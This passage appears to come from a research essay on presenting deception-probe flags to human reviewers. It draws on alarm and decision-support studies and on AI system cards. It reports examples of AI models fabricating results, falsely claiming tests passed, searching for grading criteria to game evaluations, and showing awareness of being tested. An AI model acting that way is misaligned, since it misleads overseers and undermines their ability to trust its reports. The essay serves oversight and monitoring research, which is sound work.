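Other field data suggest that controllers put up with even more unhelpful alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures could include some true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

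Air traffic controllers can often see a conflict developing on their own screens, so they don't depend on the alert to find it. Reviewers of probe flags can't spot a lie themselves when the transcript contains no sign of it.

### Do graded alarms help?

A single-level alarm gives the same signal for a near-certain fault and a doubtful one. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) proposed alarms that also indicate how likely the event is. In an experiment with only four participants, people did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A computer indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

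*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test, with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant. In every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the two systems compared each gave 68 alerts. One system had a single kind of alert, while the other divided the 68 into 16 red alarms and 52 amber warnings. Only half of the participants could check containers.

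| Alert | Share that were right | Acted on when checking was impossible | Checked when checking was possible | Acted on without a check when checking was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level alarm | 43% | about 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded system, red alarm | 88% | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| Graded system, amber warning | 29% | 31% | 92% | 1% |

Participants with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions than those with the other system when they could not check, and equally good decisions when they could. They filled more orders in both conditions. When checks were available, they saved time by acting on most red alarms without checking.

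Graded alerts seem to have reduced needless repairs without catching more faults. If participants who could not check chose at random among alerts of the same level, those with the single-level alarm would have repaired about 20 of the 29 faulty containers it flagged, along with 27 good ones. Those with the graded system would have repaired about 19 faulty containers and 13 good ones.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) confirmed this pattern in a later experiment with 44 students. It compared systems with two, three and four levels, counting the green light as a level. The three- and four-level systems reduced needless repairs but not missed faults. Students made fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three, but they seemed to simplify the four-level system. On average, they acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of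 the 18 upper warnings and one of the 34 lower warnings, although about six of those 34 were correct.

If people treat four levels as two, a single-level alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 59 students, who could not check the alarms. They compared a three-level system, a four-level system, a lenient single-level alarm and a strict one. The strict alarm sounded only when the four-level system would have given a red alarm or an upper warning.

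Students were best at telling faulty containers from good ones when they used the strict alarm. They also missed the fewest faults with it, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. Based on the reported rates, it flagged about 23 of 30 faulty containers, while the lenient alarm flagged 29. But students followed the strict alarm consistently, so they repaired nearly every faulty container it flagged. Students with the lenient alarm ignored so many alerts that they missed more faults overall. Students did better with the four-level system than with the lenient alarm, but not reliably better than with the three-level system.

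Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, found that 48 participants made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, and did equally well with four and five. A fourth level may therefore help somewhat, but no study here shows a benefit from a fifth.

Most of the favourable evidence on graded alerts comes from one Berlin laboratory and one simulated task. Elsewhere, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from three-level alerts, which increased student pilots' tracking error by about 7% in their first experiment. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, the Berlin group's Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) also found no advantage for graded alarms when checks took longer. Graded alarms should help more when checks are slow, because each skipped check saves more time, so the earlier benefit may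 depend on details of the task that researchers don't yet understand.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (2026) compared a "danger" or "safe" verdict with a four-level scale from "danger" to "safe" in subway baggage screening. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and 30% of the bags contained a target. With the two-level verdict, participants distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones better when the system was more reliable. With the four-level scale, they did best at 80%. The paper suggests that ambiguous messages from a highly accurate system needlessly complicate decisions.

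The study tested 21 people and analysed 18, with six at each reliability level. The drop between 80% and 90% reliability comes from comparing six people with six others, so differences in skill could explain it. Response times did not differ reliably, so they don't show that the four-level scale took more thought. The result is a reason to test graded flags before using them, but it is too weak to rule them out for an accurate detector.

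### Which accuracy figures to disclose

People who use alarms also need to know how often those alarms are right, which several figures could describe. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing the same detector to 60 participants. In each ten-second trial, participants kept a drifting circle on a target and could switch to another screen to look for a person in four drone photographs. A detector called out "Danger" when it recognised a threat and was otherwise silent. Each participant did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

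The last two columns below show how often participants relied on the detector's silence, neither reporting a threat nor looking at the photographs.

| What participants knew about the detector | Figures for the less reliable detector | Relied on silence, less reliable detector | Relied on silence, more reliable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were right, and share of silences that were right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 91% |
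| Share of all its outputs that were right | 74% | 47% | 80% |
| Share of threats it detected, and share of safe cases where it stayed silent | 87% and 69% | 38% | 60% |

Participants who knew only the detection rates in the last row checked the photographs far more often than they needed to, which hurt their tracking. They earned fewer points overall than either other group. The format did not reliably affect how often people acted on alerts without checking, how accurately they detected threats, or how much they said they trusted the detector.

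Du and colleagues treat 92% as roughly the ideal rate of reliance because 92% of the less reliable detector's silences were right. This is questionable, because if all silent trials look the same and the penalty for checking is always the same, the best policy is to check all of them or none. The difference in points doesn't depend on the 92% benchmark, though, and is good evidence against giving people detection rates alone. Participants also didn't know how common threats were, so they couldn't work out from the detection rates how often an alert was right. A group that knew both the detection rates and how common threats were might have done better.

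Probe papers usually report recall and the false-positive rate, which correspond to the last row. The experiment supports also giving reviewers the share of flags that are correct. The share of unflagged responses that are honest is riskier to show when lies are rare, because a reviewer could easily take the 99.97% in the earlier example as proof that the probe misses almost no lies.

### What this implies for a queue of probe flags

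None of these experiments used a deception probe, so the recommendations below are inferences from other kinds of alarm. The examples use the earlier probe, which produces 1,072 flags from 100,000 responses, and 73 of those flags are correct. They also assume that the scores for honest and deceptive responses form bell curves of equal width.

If each investigation takes an hour and reviewers have 400 hours, they can investigate 400 of the 1,072 flagged responses. They will find about 27 lies if they choose at random and about 59 if they start with the highest scores. Raising the threshold until the probe flags only 400 responses would find the same 59. Zirk and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter queue might also make reviewers less likely to skip flags, but their strict alarm was right 69% of the time, whereas only 15% of these 400 flags would be correct. Whether the team ranks the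 flags or raises the threshold, it should record the other 672 responses as unreviewed, because they still include about 14 lies.

**Number of levels.** The same 1,072 flags could be divided into two levels.

| Level | Flags | Lies | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 44 | 31% |
| Low | 928 | 29 | 3% |

Even high-level flags would be wrong about two times in three, which is closer to the amber warnings in the Berlin experiments than to the red alarms. People ignored most of those amber warnings when they could not check them. A label such as "alarm" would therefore be too strong, and it would be safer to print the share of flags at that level that turn out to be right. Both levels are above the 2% chance that justifies an investigation, so reviewers should not ignore the low level. Two levels are useful if they lead to different actions, such as reading a transcript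 the same day or within a week. Little evidence supports using more than two, especially if reviewers can already sort the queue by score.

**Access to the transcript.** For a reviewer, following a probe's flag should mean opening the transcript. Manzey and colleagues found, encouragingly, that people who could check unreliable alarms rarely ignored them. But those checks always showed whether the alarm was right, which a transcript often won't do. Suppose 7 of 100 flags are right, but the transcripts contain evidence of only half of those lies. A reviewer who counts every flag without such evidence as a false alarm will conclude that only 3 or 4 in 100 are right, and may start to ignore them. Reviewers should be able to record a flag as unresolved, and the team should not count unresolved flags as false alarms.

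It may also help if reviewers write down their own view of a transcript before they see the score, as participants in the radiography study did with their diagnoses. This would work for a sample of transcripts but not for a queue of flagged ones, because reviewers would already know that the probe had flagged them.

The students in the chemical plant knew how often their system missed faults, and they relied on it less when misses were common. Probe reviewers see false flags every day but rarely learn about a missed lie, because few people investigate unflagged responses. With experience, reviewers may therefore follow flags less often but still trust unflagged responses too much. Regular checks of unflagged responses would give them some evidence about misses, if someone can establish which of those responses were honest.

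**Rare lies.** People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists have found in visual search tasks. The alarm experiments are a poor guide here because real faults or threats made up at least 5% of their cases, and usually about 30%. A reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts would see a lie in about one of every 15. One who reads 100 unflagged transcripts a day would come across a lie about once every 37 days, and might well overlook it.

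A team could make lies less rare by adding transcripts that contain known lies. Adding five to the 100 unflagged transcripts a reviewer reads each day would bring the share of lies to about 5%. After 20 working days, the reviewer would have read 100 known lies. If they had caught 80, their true detection rate for lies of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. Reviewers should know that some transcripts are tests but not which ones. The added lies also need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult when most known examples come from models that researchers trained to lie.

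## Which ways of showing uncertainty lead to better decisions?

The information shown beside a flag can also change what reviewers do with it. Report designers can use a percentage, a word such as "likely", a range, a highlighted passage or a written explanation, and they can withhold any of these until the reviewer has formed a view. Most experiments on these choices used AI advice about subjects other than deception, and many measured only whether people trusted the AI or agreed with it.

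### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Suppose a probe judges 100 transcripts and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Three groups of reviewers see the same verdicts, each group in a different display.

| Display | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Agreement with the probe | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 80% | 70% |
| B | 66 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 80% | 82% |
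| C | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 70% |

Reviewers agree with the probe equally often with displays A and B, but they make 12 more correct decisions with B. Display C leads to as many correct decisions as A, but only because reviewers using it accept every verdict the probe gives. If the probe got worse, so that only half of its verdicts were right, and reviewers kept the same habits, those using A would be right about 60% of the time and those using C only 50%.

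Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires separate results for right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Thirteen reported how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they rejected right advice. Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute, since people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

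Even the split rates can mislead, since a reviewer who "follows" a verdict may have reached the same view alone. Many recent experiments therefore record people's answers before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. For example, reviewers might initially disagree with a probe in 70 cases, and the probe might be right in 50 of them. If they switch in 30 of those 50 and keep their own answer in 15 of the other 20, their relative AI reliance is 60% and their relative self-reliance is 75%.

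Raees and Papangelis also list which interventions improved appropriate reliance. They put showing the AI's uncertainty under "no effect", but based on only one study. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide limited evidence about specialist auditors.

### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations when it displayed high rather than low confidence. This was sensible, but it didn't improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. If the AI and a person working alone are each right 55% of the time on such cases, overruling the AI doesn't improve accuracy.

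Some reviewers are better able than others to check a probe's output. A reviewer who can rerun a coding agent's tests has a good alternative to an uncertain score, so showing the uncertainty helps them decide where to spend their time. But if a reviewer has only the model's denial to go on, they may do no better than the probe, even when its score is near the middle of the range.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with other displays on two tasks: finding the missing panel in visual patterns (100 people) and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test (80 people). The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they corrected its wrong ones.

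| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns | probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual patterns | language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic questions | nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
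| Logic questions | expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the visual task, probabilities seemed to help people catch errors, but with 20 people in each group, the differences between displays could be due to chance. In the logic task, people with probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer, and worse than the AI alone. Only the language model's explanations took people above the AI's 60%. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors in this task, so one of them may be a copying mistake, but the percentages are consistent with each other.)

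A confidence score can also be of little help when a person disagrees with an AI, which is when they need it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Each team answered a question, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its answer. When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers did little better than chance. In one example, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI gave the wrong answer, carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

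A probe could have the same weakness. Its scores might be informative overall because it ranks the easy transcripts well, but uninformative on the transcripts where an attentive reader disagrees with it. To find this out, developers would have to check the probe's accuracy on those disagreements separately.

### Calibrated numbers and adjusted ones

The confidence scores in these experiments were not always calibrated, so better-calibrated scores might have led to better decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people respond to calibration. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers who saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. After each of 20 cases, they learned what had happened.

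Recalibrating the rain model with isotonic regression cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. People's trust ratings did not reliably change, and their choices followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. An average error of nine percentage points may be too small for people to notice over 20 cases. Deception probes could have much larger calibration errors, so this result is weak evidence against calibrating them.

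The researchers also tried altering the calibrated numbers. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the probability that people perceive is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the size of the distortion. With the value of 0.71 that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 10% feels like 17% and a stated 90% feels like 79%. They ran the formula approximately in reverse, to find a number that would feel like the true one. A calibrated 80% appears on the screen as about 94%, and a calibrated 5% as about 1.6%.

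People's choices followed these adjusted forecasts more closely than the plain calibrated ones in both experiments, but their trust ratings again did not differ, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. The main analysis did not compare how often each group cancelled on rainy days or approved loans that borrowers repaid, so it does not show whether the adjustment led to better decisions. The adjustment also pushes numbers towards 0 and 100, which might make people respond more decisively even if prospect theory is not the reason.

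Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This finding is the best argument for altering the numbers shown to reviewers. The ethical objection is that a reviewer who reads "1.6%" takes it as the developers' honest estimate, when the developers believe the chance is 5% and chose 1.6% for its effect.

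Altering the displayed probability to offset reviewers' tendency to overestimate small chances can lead to mistakes. In the first section's example, a reviewer should investigate when the chance of deception is above 2%. If a 5% chance is displayed as 1.6%, a reviewer who goes by feel might treat it as 5% and investigate, but one who compares it with the 2% threshold would leave the response alone. Reviewers also couldn't correctly combine the altered number with other evidence using Bayes' theorem, or check it against how many flags turned out to be right. If they learned about the adjustment, they might try to undo it. A developer who wants reviewers to act on a 5% chance can display "5%" and explain why that is high enough to investigate.

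### Warnings on particular responses

A report could instead add a warning only to the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 people who read recorded conversations about a puzzle. In each conversation, a person described a piece and an AI chose one to place. The readers decided whether to accept the move, and most could not see the board. Only 36% of the moves were right.

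| What people read | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI seemed (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The same, with doubts added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The same, with doubts added when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 57 |

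With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Describing precisely what the AI had done helped considerably, even without mentioning uncertainty. Expressing doubt about the wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could do this only because they knew the right answers. A real system would have to use its own uncertainty, which was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves.

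Warnings based on that uncertainty made the AI seem just as unsure as the well-placed ones did, so you could not have distinguished useful warnings from useless ones by asking people how confident it seemed. People shown the badly placed warnings accepted 49% of the correct moves that carried one, compared with 87% for the same moves without it. Overall, they did slightly worse than people who saw only the description, though that difference could be due to chance.

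A "low reliability" label beside a probe's score would therefore help only if the developers had checked that the probe makes more errors on responses with that label. Identifying those responses is difficult. In Mishra and colleagues' medical study, for example, the unfamiliarity of the text was a poor predictor of when the probes would fail.

### Words and numeric ranges

Readers attach very different numbers to the same word for probability, though developers may still prefer words because a percentage can look more precise than the evidence allows. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes an early survey by Sherman Kent, in which 23 intelligence officers gave varying values for expressions common in their own reports. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another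 at least 75%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites an older study in which the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) notes that readers differ most over expressions for chances between 20% and 80%, so words are least reliable when the evidence doesn't strongly favor either conclusion.

Some organisations define their terms in a table, but few readers look at it. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "very likely" means a chance above 90%. People who had a link to the definitions opened it about one time in eight, and their interpretations matched the official meaning 27% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 40%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication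 of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that readers took high-probability terms to mean lower probabilities than intended, and low-probability terms to mean higher ones.

The IPCC's overlapping categories may explain part of the low figure, since "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Verbal probabilities*, using a US intelligence standard whose ranges do not overlap. They asked 924 people what the writers of intelligence reports meant by each term, and measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20%. If someone answers 1 to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

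The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the range in brackets. A linked table and a pop-up box made little difference. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports another experiment, with 1,202 people and a NATO standard, in which readers understood the writer's meaning better when they saw a range, with or without the word, than when they saw the word alone.

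This is good evidence for printing numbers where the reader will see them. But the experiments only tested whether people could recover the intended number, and didn't measure whether it improved their decisions. People who saw the brackets could also copy the range, yet the average overlap was only two thirds.

Even a correctly defined probability word can lead a reviewer to the wrong action, because it doesn't show whether the probability is high enough to act on. Under the US standard, a flag that is right 6.8% of the time would be labelled "very unlikely (5–20%)". A busy reviewer might skip it, even though investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance that a flag is right exceeds 2%.

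### Uncertainty about the probability itself

The range after "very unlikely" only defines the term. Showing how sure someone is about a particular estimate requires a different range, like the earlier one of 3% to 14% for the share of all flags that are right, which was based on 100 investigated flags. A reader who sees "5–20%" in one place and "3–14%" in another could easily confuse the two kinds of range. *On measuring agreement* suggests dropping terms like "very unlikely" altogether, so that a range can refer only to the analyst's own uncertainty.

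Such an interval often makes no difference to a single decision. The expected losses from flagging a response and from leaving it alone both change linearly with the chance of deception, so the decision depends only on the average estimate of that chance. The interval is more useful when reviewers can collect more evidence before deciding. If an investigation is worthwhile when the chance of deception is above 2%, an interval of 3% to 14% supports investigating. If each investigation took five hours instead of one, the threshold would be 10%, which is inside the interval. A team could then check another hundred flags before deciding how to treat the rest.

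There is little direct evidence on how such intervals affect people who review detector output. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people were less confident in their decisions with a design labelled "w/ UV", apparently for uncertainty visualisation, than with one labelled "w/o UV". Whether lower confidence is an improvement depends on how often those decisions were wrong, so an experiment with intervals would need to check whether reviewers' decisions were correct.

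### Highlights and written explanations

A linear probe scores every token, so a report can highlight the words with the highest scores. The highlights don't show why those scores are high. The cause may come earlier in the text, because a token's activations also carry information about the text before it.

Of these experiments, Cohen and colleagues' visual task came closest to testing highlights. One group saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the AI's answer, and they were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer. Raees and Papangelis likewise list explanations based on input features under "no effect".

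*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people which suggest that explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice only when checking the advice takes less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the trivia tournaments, where teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Highlighting "all tests passed" could help in the same way, because it directs the reviewer to the test log, but highlighting "I have no hidden goals" gives the reviewer nothing to check.

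An explanation that can't be checked may still make people more confident. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining either an AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change people's confidence, which averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in every group.

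Letting people test an explanation may give them a better basis for trust. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool that listed which internal components had influenced an image classifier. At first, the practitioners could only read the list. Once they could weaken or strengthen a component and see whether the classification changed, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded. The sample was small and the faults were easy to spot, so it isn't clear whether the tool would help with subtle ones.

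### Descriptions of activations

A newer kind of display uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models, to translate activations into English. One model writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction point in nearly the same direction as the original. The description is an appealing addition to a bare score because it reads like an account of what the model was thinking.

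The descriptions can contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported claims, and proposed a training signal that limits this increase. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced the number of false claims, and tested whether descriptions could help an auditor catch a model's silent fabrications. Results on all of their tests improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training.

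A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this by considering a consistent change of vocabulary. Suppose the model that writes the description always swaps "honest" and "deceptive", and the model that reconstructs the activation swaps them back first. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth.

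A more likely problem is that a description fits the truth but also fits other explanations. Suppose that a coding agent falsely reports that all its tests passed, and the description reads "summarising test results, expecting the user to approve". That would be accurate whether the agent was lying or had misread the log, so it can seem to confirm whichever explanation the reviewer already had in mind. Training does not prevent this, because it rewards a description for matching its activation, whether or not the description rules out other explanations.

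Denamganaï tested how well descriptions of a model's activations distinguish true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The study ran 96 logged conversations between people and a chatbot through a small Qwen model and recorded its activations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. An AI judge read the description of the activation and picked the account that the description supported. The score is the chance that the judge prefers the true account to a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

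| What the judge read | True account against accounts of other conversations | True account against altered versions of itself |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| The description of the activation | 0.857 | 0.615 |

The descriptions usually revealed which conversation they came from, so they would look right to a reviewer who compared them with the transcripts. But they barely helped the judge reject a false account of the same conversation. The judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with one from a different conversation, because the wording of the accounts gave some answers away. The right description therefore closed only 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model.

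A reviewer could settle those cases by reading the transcript, so the study also tested something the transcript doesn't reveal. The researchers put a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question in the prompt, then reran the model without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and AI judges recovered little from them.

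A deception reviewer is most likely to face this situation, where the activations contain information that doesn't show in the text. A probe's score could then be right while a fluent description beside it supports a different conclusion or is irrelevant. The test covered two fairly small models, with activations read at a single token, and used AI judges instead of people. Human reviewers might notice things the AI judges missed, but they might also trust a well-written description too much.

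### Judging before seeing the score

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they accept the advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer or write down why the AI might be wrong. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and *AI Watchdog* summarises earlier work as finding that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

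Such interventions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the interventions that most reduced overreliance often struck participants as frustrating or cumbersome. Reviewers who are frustrated by having to write something before they see the score may write whatever lets them reach it fastest.

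Committing to an answer can also make people stick with it. In Cohen and colleagues' three-step experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps people whose confident answer is right, but it makes them more likely to reject useful advice when that answer is wrong.

This can go wrong when there is more than one source of advice. The trivia teams always answered first, and when one of the two AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A reviewer who has decided that a model is honest could likewise accept a low score from one detector and dismiss a high score from another. Showing each detector's recall for the relevant kind of lie might help, since a low score from a detector that misses most such lies is weak evidence that the model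 is honest.

Whether reviewers should give a judgement before seeing the probe's score therefore depends on whether they or the probe are better at the task. A reviewer who can check a coding agent's work has a sound basis for an independent view, and writing it down first makes a wrong score less likely to change it. If the transcript contains no sign of the lie, the reviewer's first impression is close to a guess, and committing to it would mainly make them more likely to reject a correct score. It may then be better for the reviewer to record what evidence they looked for and found, without reaching a verdict, before they see the score.

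The time this takes matters more when a team is investigating many flags than when it is deciding whether to release a model. Five extra minutes on each of the 1,072 flags in the earlier example would take 89 hours, more than a fifth of the team's 400 hours for investigations. For a release decision, a few auditors may spend weeks on a single model, so an hour spent writing down their estimates before they open the probe results would add very little to their work.

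## What should a probe report say, and how can it be tested on its readers?

Anthropic already publishes readings of its Claude models' activations in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models.

### Internal readings in system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many "features", each of which tends to become active with a particular concept. They picked features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). They periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each of these features in each one. If that peak reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, they flagged the transcript.

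Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team discarded groups where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most concerning of the remaining groups. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work.

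The card offers such episodes as evidence that this kind of monitoring can be useful, and a few good cases are enough to support that. But its account of the monitoring doesn't give the number of transcripts sampled, the number flagged, the share of flags that pointed to a real problem or the contents of the calibration set. A reader can't work out how often a flag was right or how much the monitoring missed. The 99th-percentile threshold applies to each feature separately, so the overall false-positive rate can exceed 1%. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would pass at least one threshold. Long transcripts also give each feature more chances to reach a high peak.

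Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a different method. A Claude-based investigator searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English descriptions. Claude grouped the findings, people reviewed them, and each behaviour received a rating from one to five for how much the internal state revealed about the model's motives.

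One finding was "fabrication awareness". In a coding session where it could not run code, the model reported that one strategy had won "in my runs", while the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". According to the card, none of the patterns indicates significant misalignment.

The same card gives sample sizes and 95% confidence intervals for many behavioural tests, such as 904 prompts for the MASK honesty benchmark. It gives no comparable figures for the investigator. The most useful figure would be how often the investigator reports fabrication when a model actually ran the simulation. Behavioural monitoring had also already flagged the transcripts as concerning. The exercise could therefore explain suspicious behaviour, but it wasn't a search for lies that leave no trace in behaviour, which is where reading activations would add the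 most.

Even a published number can be hard to interpret. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect this awareness to something the model did. A model that recognised the test but behaved the same would score 5 at most, so the 43% excludes such cases. cheema objects that the wording obscures how often the model recognised a test, and that the card gives little information about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

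These are partly problems with system cards in general. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that the card reports declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". It found similar limitations in the other companies' cards, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than they do about comparisons with other models. Simula's criticisms concern benchmarks and safety tests rather than probes, but outsiders have even more trouble verifying a probe's readings, since they rarely have access to a commercial model's activations.

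### Two reports on one flagged response

Suppose that a coding agent tells its user "All 214 tests passed", and a probe gives the reply a score of 0.97. A bare report might read:

> Deception detected. Confidence: 97%.

A reviewer could misread 97% as the chance that the agent lied, the probe's accuracy, or the share of lies the probe catches. A full report on the same reply could contain seven items. The figures are invented, but the error rates are close to those of the probe in the earlier examples.

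| Item | Text of the report | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The probe's target is statements that the agent believes are false. It does not measure intent to harm. | inference |
| Score | 0.97, which is not a 97% chance of a lie. Of 2,000 honest test reports by this agent, 4 scored this high or higher (99.8th percentile). | inference |
| Error rates | In tests on this agent, the probe flagged 146 of 200 lies about test results (73%) and 20 of 2,000 honest reports (1%). | evidence |
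| Meaning of a flag | If 1 in 10 reports is a lie, about 9 in 10 flags are right. If 1 in 100 is, about 4 in 10 are right. If 1 in 1,000 is, about 7 in 100 are right. | evidence |
| Fit with the tests | The model and the kind of task are the same. This conversation is longer than any in the tests. | inference |
| Known false flags | Honest admissions of earlier mistakes, discussion of fraud, and fiction can all raise the score. | inference |
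| Next check | Rerun the tests on a clean copy of the code (ten minutes). If any fail, see whether the agent's own log showed the failure. Do not suspend the agent because of this flag alone. | evidence |

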